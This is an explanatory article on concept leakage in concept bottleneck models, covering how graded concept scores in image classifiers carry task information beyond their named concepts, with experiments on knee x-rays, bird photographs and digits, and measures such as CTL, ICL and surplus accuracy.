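# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models and the meaning of named predicates

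## What is a concept bottleneck model and what does it promise?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its answer in two steps. It first takes an input, usually an image, and predicts a set of *concepts*, which are properties that people have named in advance, such as "has black wings" or "bone spur". It then computes the final answer, such as the species of a bird or the severity of a disease, from those predictions alone. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to answer through a very large number of unnamed intermediate values, so a doctor who disagrees with the answer has no named properties to inspect or correct.

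An engineer can also treat a concept, such as "pedestrian present", as a *predicate*, a true-or-false statement, and build it into a rule or a safety proof. Both uses assume that the network's value for "bone spur" indicates whether there is a bone spur. From 2021 on, researchers found that such values often carry information about the answer that the concept names do not cover. They call this *concept leakage*, and it is one of several ways a learned predicate can fail to match its name.

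*CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces concept bottleneck models to attribute-based methods from 2009, which required people to annotate the concepts of every training example. Ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate than those early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its present name. Many later versions do without hand-made annotations because networks such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text, can supply the concepts.

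### The two parts and how to train them

Koh and colleagues use a radiologist grading osteoarthritis of the knee as their running example. The first part of the model, the *concept encoder* g, maps an x-ray *x* to a list of numbers, one for each concept, such as how narrow the joint space is or how large the bone spurs are. These numbers are the *concept scores*, written ĉ = g(x). The second part, the *head* f, takes only these scores and outputs a severity grade ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

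A concept bottleneck model is easy to build. Koh and colleagues start from a standard image network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. Each training example must therefore include an input x, its *concept labels* c (the values that human annotators gave), and its *task label* y (the correct final answer). After training, the model needs only x to make a prediction.

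There are three ways to fit the two parts. In the formulas below, the loss L_Y measures how far the predicted answer is from the task label, L_C does the same for a single concept, i indexes the training examples, and j indexes the concepts.

*Independent training* fits the encoder to the concept labels and the head to the true concept labels, each without regard to the other:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

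*Sequential training* fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to the encoder's own scores, mistakes included:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

*Joint training* fits both at once, with a weight λ > 0 on the concepts:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

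Joint training becomes sequential training as λ grows without limit, while shrinking λ towards zero makes the concepts stop mattering and leaves an ordinary network. An independent head is trained only on true concept labels but receives imperfect predicted scores at test time. A sequential head is trained on predicted scores, so it can adjust to their errors. Joint training can also change the encoder's concepts to suit the head. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes joint training as often the most accurate at classification, though its concepts can drift from their intended meanings.

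Models also differ in the form of the score they pass to the head. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder first produces an unbounded number, the *logit*. A function called the sigmoid then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the concept is present. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. A model with *logit concepts* passes the head the logit, one with *soft concepts* passes the probability, and one with *hard concepts* passes only a 0 or 1. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, implement the hard version by averaging the head's answers over the possible combinations of 0s and 1s, weighted by the encoder's probabilities. The choice matters because a head that receives soft scores can treat 0.7 and 0.9 differently, even though both amount to "probably present". Some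 newer designs represent each concept by a vector of numbers instead of a single score.

### The two standard datasets

Much of the evidence about these models comes from two collections of images that Koh and colleagues used.

The first comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients who have or are at risk of osteoarthritis of the knee. It contains 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 patients, and each x-ray shows one knee at one visit. The task label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, here on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists also graded 18 clinical features. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, which left ten: bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space, each at several places in the knee. Radiologists use these features to assign the overall grade, so the ten concepts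 should cover much of the information needed to predict it.

The second is CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, label every photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes. The workers were not bird experts, and one might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned up this noise by majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. Every photograph of a species thus carries the same 112 labels, even if the wings are out of sight, so strictly speaking the labels describe the species and not the picture.

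### Accuracy

Earlier concept models were less accurate than ordinary networks, so Koh and colleagues first had to show that the bottleneck no longer reduced accuracy much. Error on CUB is the share of wrong answers, and error on OAI is the root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted and true values. A standard network has no concept scores, so for its row Koh and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, a *probe*, to recover the concepts from the network's internal values.

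| Model | CUB task error | CUB concept error | OAI task error | OAI concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

The bottleneck does not hurt performance on the x-rays, and the sequential and joint models do slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, an independent model misidentifies 24% and a standard network 17.5%, and joint training closes a little under two thirds of that gap. Koh and colleagues remark in passing that the joint model "is allowed to modify the concepts to improve task performance", a detail that seems important in hindsight.

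The concept error of about 0.03 on CUB means that three or four of the 112 concepts are wrong per photograph. On average, a concept has about one positive label for every nine negative ones, so a program that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The bottleneck models do clearly better than that. Their average F1 score, which does not count correct "absent" answers, was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the probe on the standard network.

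Koh and colleagues also pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the pairings for the test, so that a network that had relied on the background would fail. The standard network's error rose to 0.627, while the three bottleneck models' errors stayed between 0.48 and 0.50. Each concept belongs to many species and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poorer guide to a concept than to a species. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

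### Correcting a concept

These models are distinctive because they allow an *intervention*, in which a person replaces a predicted concept score with the correct value and the head recomputes the answer without retraining. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, an animal classifier gives the concept "two-legged" a probability of 0.9 and predicts "Tyrannosaurus" with 90% confidence. When the user sets "two-legged" to 0, the answer changes to "cat". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that an intervention can also work as a hint. For example, a radiologist who already knows about a bone spur can enter it before the model has processed the image.

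Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by using the dataset's labels in place of a human expert's corrections. On OAI, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger gain than any choice of training scheme had produced. With all ten corrected, the independent model did better than the other two, although it had been slightly worse before any correction. This makes sense because its head had been trained on true labels.

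In two of their experiments, correcting a joint model's concepts did not improve its answers. When they trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ at only 0.01, which gave the task far more weight than the concepts, correction made the answers slightly worse. On CUB, where they corrected related concepts together (all the wing colours at once, for instance), interventions substantially improved the independent and sequential models but did not help the joint model, the most accurate of the three. This may be partly because the joint model's head takes logits. No true logit exists to copy in, so they substituted an extreme value from the training data, the 5th or the 95th percentile. A joint model whose head takes probabilities responded better to correction, but its initial error was higher (0.224 instead of 0.199). Even the good CUB results are optimistic, as they acknowledge, because the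 simulated expert never makes a mistake.

### The promise and its condition

The promise of a concept bottleneck model is that its answer depends on the input only through the named concepts, so a person can read the concepts to see why the model gave its answer, and correct them to change it. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that because all information passes through the bottleneck on its way from input to output, the concepts should explain the prediction well.

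In other models that use concepts, correcting a concept may not correct the answer. A network can predict the concepts and the answer side by side from the same internal values, and Koh and colleagues found that such a network had the lowest error on CUB (0.162) of any model they tried. But editing its concepts does not change its answer, because the answer is not computed from them. If the head receives both the concepts and some unnamed values from the image, an edit does affect the answer, but the unnamed values form a *side channel* that may carry the same concept to the head uncorrected.

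Koh and colleagues state that the validity of interventions on a concept bottleneck model "depends on the alignment between its predicted concepts" and the true ones. They propose to estimate this alignment by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. But they add in a footnote that if the held-out data are skewed, "models that learn spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy".

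The architecture guarantees that the answer depends on the image only through the *scores*. To conclude that it depends only on the named *concepts*, we must also assume that each score carries exactly the information its name covers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that in practice the scores carry additional information.

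### Measuring information

Measuring how much more requires a unit of information. *Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. *Mutual information*, written I, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) defines it as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y minus what remains once X is known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are statistically independent (Learned-Miller, 2013, *Entropy and Mutual Information*).

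Suppose four bird species are equally common, and two of them have black wings. Before anyone looks at a bird, the uncertainty about its species is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Learning the true label for "black wings" leaves two possible species, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the label carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the species. The output of a wing detector that is wrong one time in ten, whatever the species, carries only about 0.53 bits.

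If the photograph determines the species, it carries 2 bits of information about the species, and the wing label supplies only 1 of them. The other bit is what the image X adds about the answer Y once the concepts C are known, written I(Y;X|C) = 1. A concept set is *complete* when this quantity is zero. Adding a concept such as "hooked beak", true of one species in each pair, would make this set complete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most concept bottleneck models tacitly assume completeness and that real datasets usually lack it.

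According to the *data processing inequality*, a theorem about mutual information, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The head only processes the scores, so its answer can carry no more information about the species than the scores do. If a model whose only concept is "black wings" tells all four species apart without error, its score must carry 2 bits about the species. The true label carries 1 bit, and the extra bit is concept leakage.

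## How does extra information get into a concept score?

If an animal classifier's only concepts are "fur" and "tail", the true concept labels are the same for every photograph of a cat or a dog, because both animals have both. A head that receives only those labels can only guess which animal it is. Havasi and colleagues describe how such a model can still get the animals right. The encoder outputs a slightly higher probability for "fur" than for "tail" when the photograph shows a cat, and the reverse when it shows a dog. The head compares the two numbers to identify the animal. Both scores may be close to 1, and so correct in the ordinary sense, but their order carries a bit of information that neither name covers.

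Such a code can arise unintentionally through *training pressure*, because joint training adjusts the encoder to improve the final answer as well as the concept scores. But even an encoder trained without the task label produces graded scores that keep some detail about the input, and a head can learn to use this *retained information*.

### Training pressure

The fur-and-tail code lowers the total loss. Suppose an encoder without the code gives both concepts a probability of 0.99. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, a concept that is present and gets probability p has a loss of −ln p. Lowering one of the two scores from 0.99 to 0.97 therefore adds about 0.02 to the concept loss, while the task loss falls from ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from guessing between two equally common animals, to almost nothing. The weight λ on the concept loss would have to exceed about 34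 before this code stopped lowering the total loss. Even then, the encoder could use a gap between 0.99 and 0.989, which adds about a twentieth as much concept loss, provided the head multiplied the difference by a large enough weight. Raising λ is thus more likely to shrink the gap than to remove it.

Because of the code, a correct intervention can also make the model's answer wrong. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, with "fur" at 0.97 and "tail" at 0.99. A user who sees that the dog has fur sets "fur" to 1. Now "fur" exceeds "tail", and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". Something similar may well have happened in Koh and colleagues' joint x-ray model with λ at 0.01, whose error rose slightly when they corrected its concepts.

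Havasi and colleagues trained joint models with soft concepts on the CUB bird photographs at several values of λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy from 75.4% to 82.7%, while the share of photographs with all 112 concepts right stayed at about 48%. At 0.01, the model still identified the species in 82.1% of the photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%, so its concept scores still encoded the species even though they described the bird poorly.

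If training pressure is strong, a joint model should do well with hardly any concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the OAI knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck, using each of the ten concepts in turn, with λ = 1. For comparison, they gave a head the true value of the same concept. They measured root mean square error on the severity grade, averaged over five training runs.

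| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept does almost as well as a joint model with ten, and it hardly matters which concept is used. The tenth concept is among the least useful when the head gets its true value (an error of 0.80), yet the joint model built on it has the lowest error of the ten single-concept models (0.44). A single number that the designers named after one feature of the knee evidently carries most of the information the network can extract about the overall grade.

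Sequential and independent models stay much closer to the head given the true concept. This fits the explanation, since the task label doesn't influence the encoder in either scheme. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that achieves what concept bottleneck models are meant to achieve. On CUB, they also compared each concept's contribution to a model's answers with its contribution to the answers of a head given the true labels. The agreement was weaker for the joint model (R² of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for the sequential one (0.47).

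Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could state exactly what a concept leaves out, which no one can do with real x-rays. Each example has three independent random coordinates, x, y and z, and the task is to decide whether at least two of them are positive. The natural concepts are "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive". The encoder receives seven numbers computed from the coordinates. In the most interesting case, they trained a joint model on the concepts for x and y only, with two units in the bottleneck.

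A head given the true labels of those two concepts can be at most 75% accurate. Half of the time x and y have the same sign, which determines the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on z, and the head can do no better than chance. A more sensitive measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The maximum here is 0.875, because in a quarter of such pairs x and y have different signs in both examples, so the head can only rank them by chance. An ordinary network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the true labels reached exactly this maximum, while the joint model reached 0.999.

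The missing sign of z can only have passed through the two scores. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by predicting "z is positive" from each score separately and obtained AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, where a pure score would have given 0.5. AUCs of this size are compatible with almost complete transmission. For example, a score could always be higher for positive x than for negative x and, within each of those halves, always higher for positive z. Its AUC for z would be exactly 0.75, but anyone who knew which range of scores matched each combination of signs could read off both signs without error.

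The code made each score slightly worse at predicting its own concept, as the loss calculation would suggest. The AUC was 0.97 or 0.98, compared with more than 0.999 in a joint model with all three concepts. But each score in that complete model also predicted the other two concepts, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67, although the three are independent of one another. Perhaps each score shifted a little towards the final answer, which depends on all three. The head can also be misleading about the task. Mahinpei and colleagues report that "x is positive" appeared more important in the learned head than it really is.

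### Retained information

Mahinpei and colleagues showed with a test on handwritten digits that extra information can get into concept scores even when the encoder is trained first and frozen before the task label is introduced.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but neither the training nor the test images included any 4s or 5s. The correct label for both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, so the labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even.

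Mahinpei and colleagues first trained the encoder, a small network that ends in a sigmoid, on these concept labels alone. They then froze it and trained a head of the same design to predict "odd" or "even" from the encoder's two scores, each a probability. The head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Since the head cannot create information, a standard bound linking accuracy to mutual information implies that the two scores must have carried at least 0.11 bits about whether the digit was odd.

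The explanation lies in what a probability from a neural network measures. The encoder draws a *decision surface*, a boundary in the space of possible inputs, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. In the simplest encoder, the surface is flat and the score is

$$\hat c = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad w \cdot x + b = \lVert w \rVert \, d(x),$$

where σ is the sigmoid, w and b are learned numbers, and d(x) is the distance of the input from the surface, counted as negative on the "no" side. The sigmoid always increases, so anyone who knows w can recover d(x) from the score. Whatever this distance reveals about the answer, the score reveals too.

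Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with points in a plane. The points form four clusters, and within each value of the concept, half of the points have task label 0 and half have task label 1. Knowing the true concept is therefore no help with the task. A horizontal line through the origin separates the points with the concept from those without it. If the score is simply the sigmoid of a point's height above that line, the cluster centres get these values:

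| Cluster centre | True concept | Task label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

A head that receives only 0 or 1 cannot separate the first row from the second, but one that receives the graded score can learn that the task label changes from one band of scores to the next. In the experiment itself, which used a small neural network as the encoder, accuracy was 0.495 with hard concepts and 0.856 with soft ones.

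The digit test works the same way, except that all the images lie on the "no" side. Training pushes every score towards 0, but not equally far, and the remaining differences depend on where each image lies in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the images' first principal component, the single direction along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". A model that used only this component could tell odd from even 86% of the time, so concept scores that capture it even imprecisely can help considerably with that task.

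Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with "is a 3" and "is a 4" as the concepts. With those digits removed, soft scores gave an accuracy of 0.673 and hard scores 0.505. They also ran the test with all ten digits present, which is closer to normal use. The true concepts then determine the answer for about a fifth of the images and leave the rest to chance, so the expected accuracy is about 0.6. Hard scores gave 0.596 and soft scores 0.642. The effect is smaller here but still occurs, so it does not require removing the named digits.

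*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) instead attributes the leakage in the digit test to *domain shift*, a difference between the training inputs and the later ones. In its account, the encoder learns its concepts from 4s and 5s and then receives other digits. The paper adds that more concept labels would increase the leakage if the unseen properties are statistically related to the labelled ones, because a score that matches the labelled properties better also reveals more about the unseen ones. This account is plausible for a detector that has to handle unfamiliar inputs, and domain shift may add to leakage, but leakage can occur without it. In the original test, neither the training nor the test images contained a 4 or a 5. Lockhart and colleagues also found strong leakage in a version with points in a plane where no point had the concept (0.981 with soft scores, 0.474 with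 hard ones).

How much of the input can pass through concept scores depends on how many scores there are. In another artificial example, Mahinpei and colleagues used inputs with only two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the task label with 74.5% accuracy, and the encoder recognised the concepts with 87.0% accuracy. A sequential model, which combines the two steps, predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy. This was better than either step alone and not far below the 99.3% of a network that worked directly from the features. Three scores are more than enough to encode two features, and a plot of the scores looked like a slightly distorted copy of the original data. This encoder had no final sigmoid. Adding one lowered the accuracy to 89.5%, because squeezing the scores towards 0 and 1 distorted the layout more and made the task harder for the head to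 learn.

Even concepts with no human meaning can carry extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues defined such concepts for images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 using random *hyperplanes*, flat surfaces that divide the space of images in two. For each concept, they drew a random coefficient between 0 and 1 for every pixel, summed the pixel values weighted by these coefficients, and labelled the image "true" if the sum was below a random threshold. They then trained sequential models to tell odd digits from even ones, and compared them with models that received the hard values of the same concepts.

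| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99%. Surprisingly, arbitrary yes-or-no questions already lift the accuracy in the hard-concept column well above 50%. The concepts are perhaps less arbitrary than they sound. All the coefficients are positive, so each concept roughly means "this image contains less ink than a certain amount", and a 1 usually contains less ink than a 0. The concepts are therefore very similar, which may also be why accuracy with hard concepts stops improving after about 50. Leakage accounts for the gap between the columns, which grows from 3 percentage points with one concept to 14 with a hundred. The information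 in the hard labels doesn't count as leakage, however odd the concepts may be.

A concept score that predicts the label well is therefore poor evidence that the concept itself matters. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease. A researcher could easily conclude that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data, even if they don't. The tremor score could predict Parkinson's in the same way that the "is a 4" score predicts whether digits are odd or even in data without a single 4.

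### Which training scheme is open to which

Independent and sequential training produce the same encoder and differ only in the head.

| Training scheme | Task label influences the encoder | Graded scores retain detail about the input | Head learns from those scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | no | yes | no |
| Sequential | no | yes | yes |
| Joint | yes | yes | yes |

Joint training allows leakage through both training pressure and retained information. Sequential training removes the pressure, but the head can still learn any pattern in the scores. An independent head trains on true concept labels, so it can't learn what the difference between scores of 0.12 and 0.27 might mean.

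Whether an independent model leaks therefore depends on where one looks. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage by the contents of the scores. A score Ĉᵢ has task leakage (*concepts-task leakage* in the terms used here) if it carries more information about the answer than the true concept does, and *interconcept leakage* if it carries more about some other concept:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), \qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

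By this definition, an independent model leaks exactly as much as a sequential one with the same encoder. Yet Espinosa Zarlenga also writes that independent models are commonly considered to have very little leakage, which makes sense only if leakage means the extra information the head uses. That information matters to someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, but everything the scores contain matters more to someone who plans to feed them into another program, perhaps one trained later.

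Extra information can reach even an independent head. In the single-concept test of Margeloiu and colleagues, the independent model had a lower error than the head given the true concept for six of the ten concepts, by up to 0.05, and a higher error for only two, even though its head had never seen a predicted value in training. This is probably because the radiologists graded these features in whole steps, while the encoder can output a value between two steps, such as 1.4. A head that has learned that higher grades mean worse arthritis will give an intermediate answer for such a value. The sequential model's error was never higher than that of the head given the true concept and was up to 0.09 lower, presumably because its head could also adapt to the scores. The joint model's gains were much larger, reaching 0.36.

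### Is confidence part of the concept?

The value 1.4 shows why it is hard to say what counts as "extra" information. A bone spur can fall between two grades, and an x-ray can leave doubt about whether there is a spur at all. A radiologist who writes "possible bone spur" conveys that doubt, which a "yes" or "no" would not, and few people would call this leakage.

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual frequencies, so that 70% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 have the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a concept score as an approximation of the probability that the concept is present given the input, P(C = 1 | X = x). Even if an encoder outputs exactly this probability, the score may still carry information about the answer that the concept label lacks, because the score can be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the label can only be 0 or 1.

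Lockhart and colleagues constructed a case in which uncertainty about a concept reveals the task label. All the points with task label 0 come from two clusters, one with the concept and one without, that lie on top of each other. The points with task label 1 come from two clusters that are well separated. No encoder can tell whether a point in the overlapping region has the concept, so the right probability there is about 0.5, while elsewhere it is close to 0 or 1. Knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the task label, but knowing whether the concept is uncertain is enough to predict it, because the concept is uncertain only where the task label is 0. Their model predicted the task label correctly 51.9% of the time with hard concepts and 99.7% of the time with soft ones.

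On a strict definition, all of this advantage is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft scores ĉ add about the answer y once the hard concepts c are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

This formula counts any informative confidence as leakage, however well calibrated it is. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes leakage more narrowly, as information that helps with the answer but is "semantically incongruent with the concept itself". Doubt about a bone spur seems more congruent with "bone spur" than a code for cats and dogs is with "fur", but the description includes no test for congruence. The paper's own leakage score compares how well predicted and true concepts predict the answer, so it too would count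 useful doubt as leakage.

A model can also take confidence into account without treating it as a clue. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues average the head's answers over the possible concept values. With a single concept of probability p, this gives

$$P(y \mid x) = p \, P(y \mid c = 1) + (1 - p) \, P(y \mid c = 0).$$

The final output is a weighted average of the head's output with the concept present and its output with the concept absent, where the weight is the concept's predicted probability, p. In the example with overlapping clusters, both outputs are 50%, so the average is 50% for any p. Because p serves only as a weight, the model cannot learn to treat uncertainty about the concept as evidence for one of the answers. This is safer for explaining answers by the concepts, but it discards information that a sensible expert might use.

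Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty about a concept in its score while removing other information. They used *Monte Carlo dropout*, running the encoder many times with some of its units switched off at random, then rounded each output to 0 or 1 and averaged the results. A point near the surface may round to 0 in some runs and 1 in others, while the exact distance of a point far from the surface no longer matters. On the overlapping clusters, accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary hard concepts to 95.2%. On the digits without 3s and 4s, it stayed at 50.2%. This suggests that the soft scores' advantage on the overlapping clusters came mostly from real uncertainty about the concept, and that their advantage on the digits did not. The result was less clear on a third dataset, where the clusters overlapped only slightly. There the method reached 59.5%, compared with 48.6% for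 hard concepts and 99.5% for soft ones.

A concept score seems better judged against the correct probability P(C = 1 | X = x) than against the label. No image in the digit test is a 4, so the correct probability of "is a 4" is 0 for all of them, and any differences between the scores are errors. The same goes for "fur" and "tail", whose correct probability is 1 for every cat and dog. The information these errors carry is extra on any reasonable view. Mahinpei and colleagues write that soft scores "unavoidably" encode the distribution of the data. This is probably true of any encoder trained for a limited time, but not of the ideal score, which would carry no information in the digit test. Whether to call the information leakage is a matter of choice only when the input leaves the concept uncertain.

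In practice, no one knows the correct probability for a given photograph, and checking calibration on average can miss small errors. A code that uses 0.99 for one animal and 0.989 for another misstates the probabilities so slightly that detecting the error would take on the order of 100,000 photographs, and CUB has only 11,788.

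## How is concept leakage measured, and what makes it larger?

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls. Plotting the scores can reveal more. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on an artificial task with two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least one is present. With independent training and hard concepts, most of the encoder's outputs for the first concept were close to 0 or 1, as they should be. In a joint model with soft concepts and λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer, although concept accuracy was essentially the same. With λ = 0.01, those scores resembled the answer more than the concept.

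Plots are hard to compare across models with a hundred concepts, so Parisini and colleagues also define two numbers, one for each form of leakage.

### Two measures from information theory

The first number, *CTL*, measures concepts-task leakage. It is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that a concept score removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. If y is the task label, the share that any quantity z removes is u(z) = I(z; y)/H(y). For concept i, with score ĉᵢ and true label cᵢ,

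$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\ u(\hat c_i) - u(c_i)\big).$$

The model's CTL is the average over all k concepts and lies between 0 and 1. A negative difference means the score carries less information about the answer than the true concept does. The formula sets negative differences to 0 because a weak detector is a different problem from leakage.

The second number, *ICL*, measures interconcept leakage. It compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the two true labels do. For any two quantities a and b, let r(a, b) be their mutual information divided by √(H(a)H(b)), an average of their entropies. Then

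$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

The model's ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts. The subtraction is needed because the true labels of different concepts are often correlated. If most birds with black wings also have black backs, a good detector of one will predict the other to that extent without any leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga measures interconcept leakage slightly differently, by comparing one concept's score with the true label of the other.

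A small example shows what CTL can detect. Suppose that a concept and the task label are independent fair coins, so that knowing the concept is no help with the task. The encoder produces these scores:

| Concept | Task label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0.9 |
| true | 0 | 0.8 |
| false | 1 | 0.2 |
| false | 0 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. Every example with the concept has a higher score than every example without it, so the AUC is 1. But the four values also reveal the task label. The score carries 1 bit about the label, the true concept carries 0 bits, and the label's entropy is 1 bit. CTL is therefore 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

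A flexible enough head can learn the four values and always answer correctly. Suppose a user checks the concept, finds that it is true, and sets the score to 1. The head then receives the same input whether the task label is 1 or 0, so it gives the same answer in both cases. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the original score was already on the correct side of 0.5.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if its CTL and ICL are both clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is statistically indistinguishable between the models. If CTL is higher in one model and ICL in the other, they draw no conclusion. This may not happen often, since Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a strong positive correlation between the two kinds of leakage in joint models trained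 on news articles with pictures. Concepts that their models detected poorly also had higher CTL. Their ICL values are not directly comparable with those of Parisini and colleagues, though, because they divide the whole difference by the entropies of the scores.

### Other ways to measure leakage

A simpler method compares accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as *surplus accuracy*,

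$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_f - \mathrm{ACC}_{\mathrm{Optimal}},\ 0),$$

where ACC_f is the model's accuracy on the task and ACC_Optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that receives only the true concepts. In the coin example, Λ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. (The leakage score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* rests on a similar comparison, between simple classifiers trained on predicted and on true concepts.) A positive Λ is convincing evidence, since the surplus can't have come from the true concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, which can legitimately exceed the bound. But Λ is useless if the concept set is complete. The best predictor is then right every time, and Λ is 0 however much the scores leak.

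Another method is to correct all k concepts and see how well the model does. Parisini and colleagues define the *intervention score* as

$$S_{int} = y_{acc}^{(k)} - y_{acc}^{*(k)},$$

where the first term is the accuracy of a head of the same design trained on the true concepts, and the second is the accuracy of the actual model after a user has corrected every concept. A high value means that the model's own head has learned to expect something that the true concepts do not contain. Parisini and colleagues treat a poor result as proof of leakage but warn that a good result does not rule it out.

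S_int misses the leakage in the coin example entirely. A head trained on the true concept is right 50% of the time, and so is the leaky model after correction, so S_int is 0. It measures how far the corrected model falls short of the accuracy the true concepts allow, rather than how much accuracy the model lost through correction. S_int also ignores accuracy when only some concepts have been corrected, and few users will correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found that training a model to do well once all its concepts are correct does not reliably prevent harm when a user corrects only some of them.

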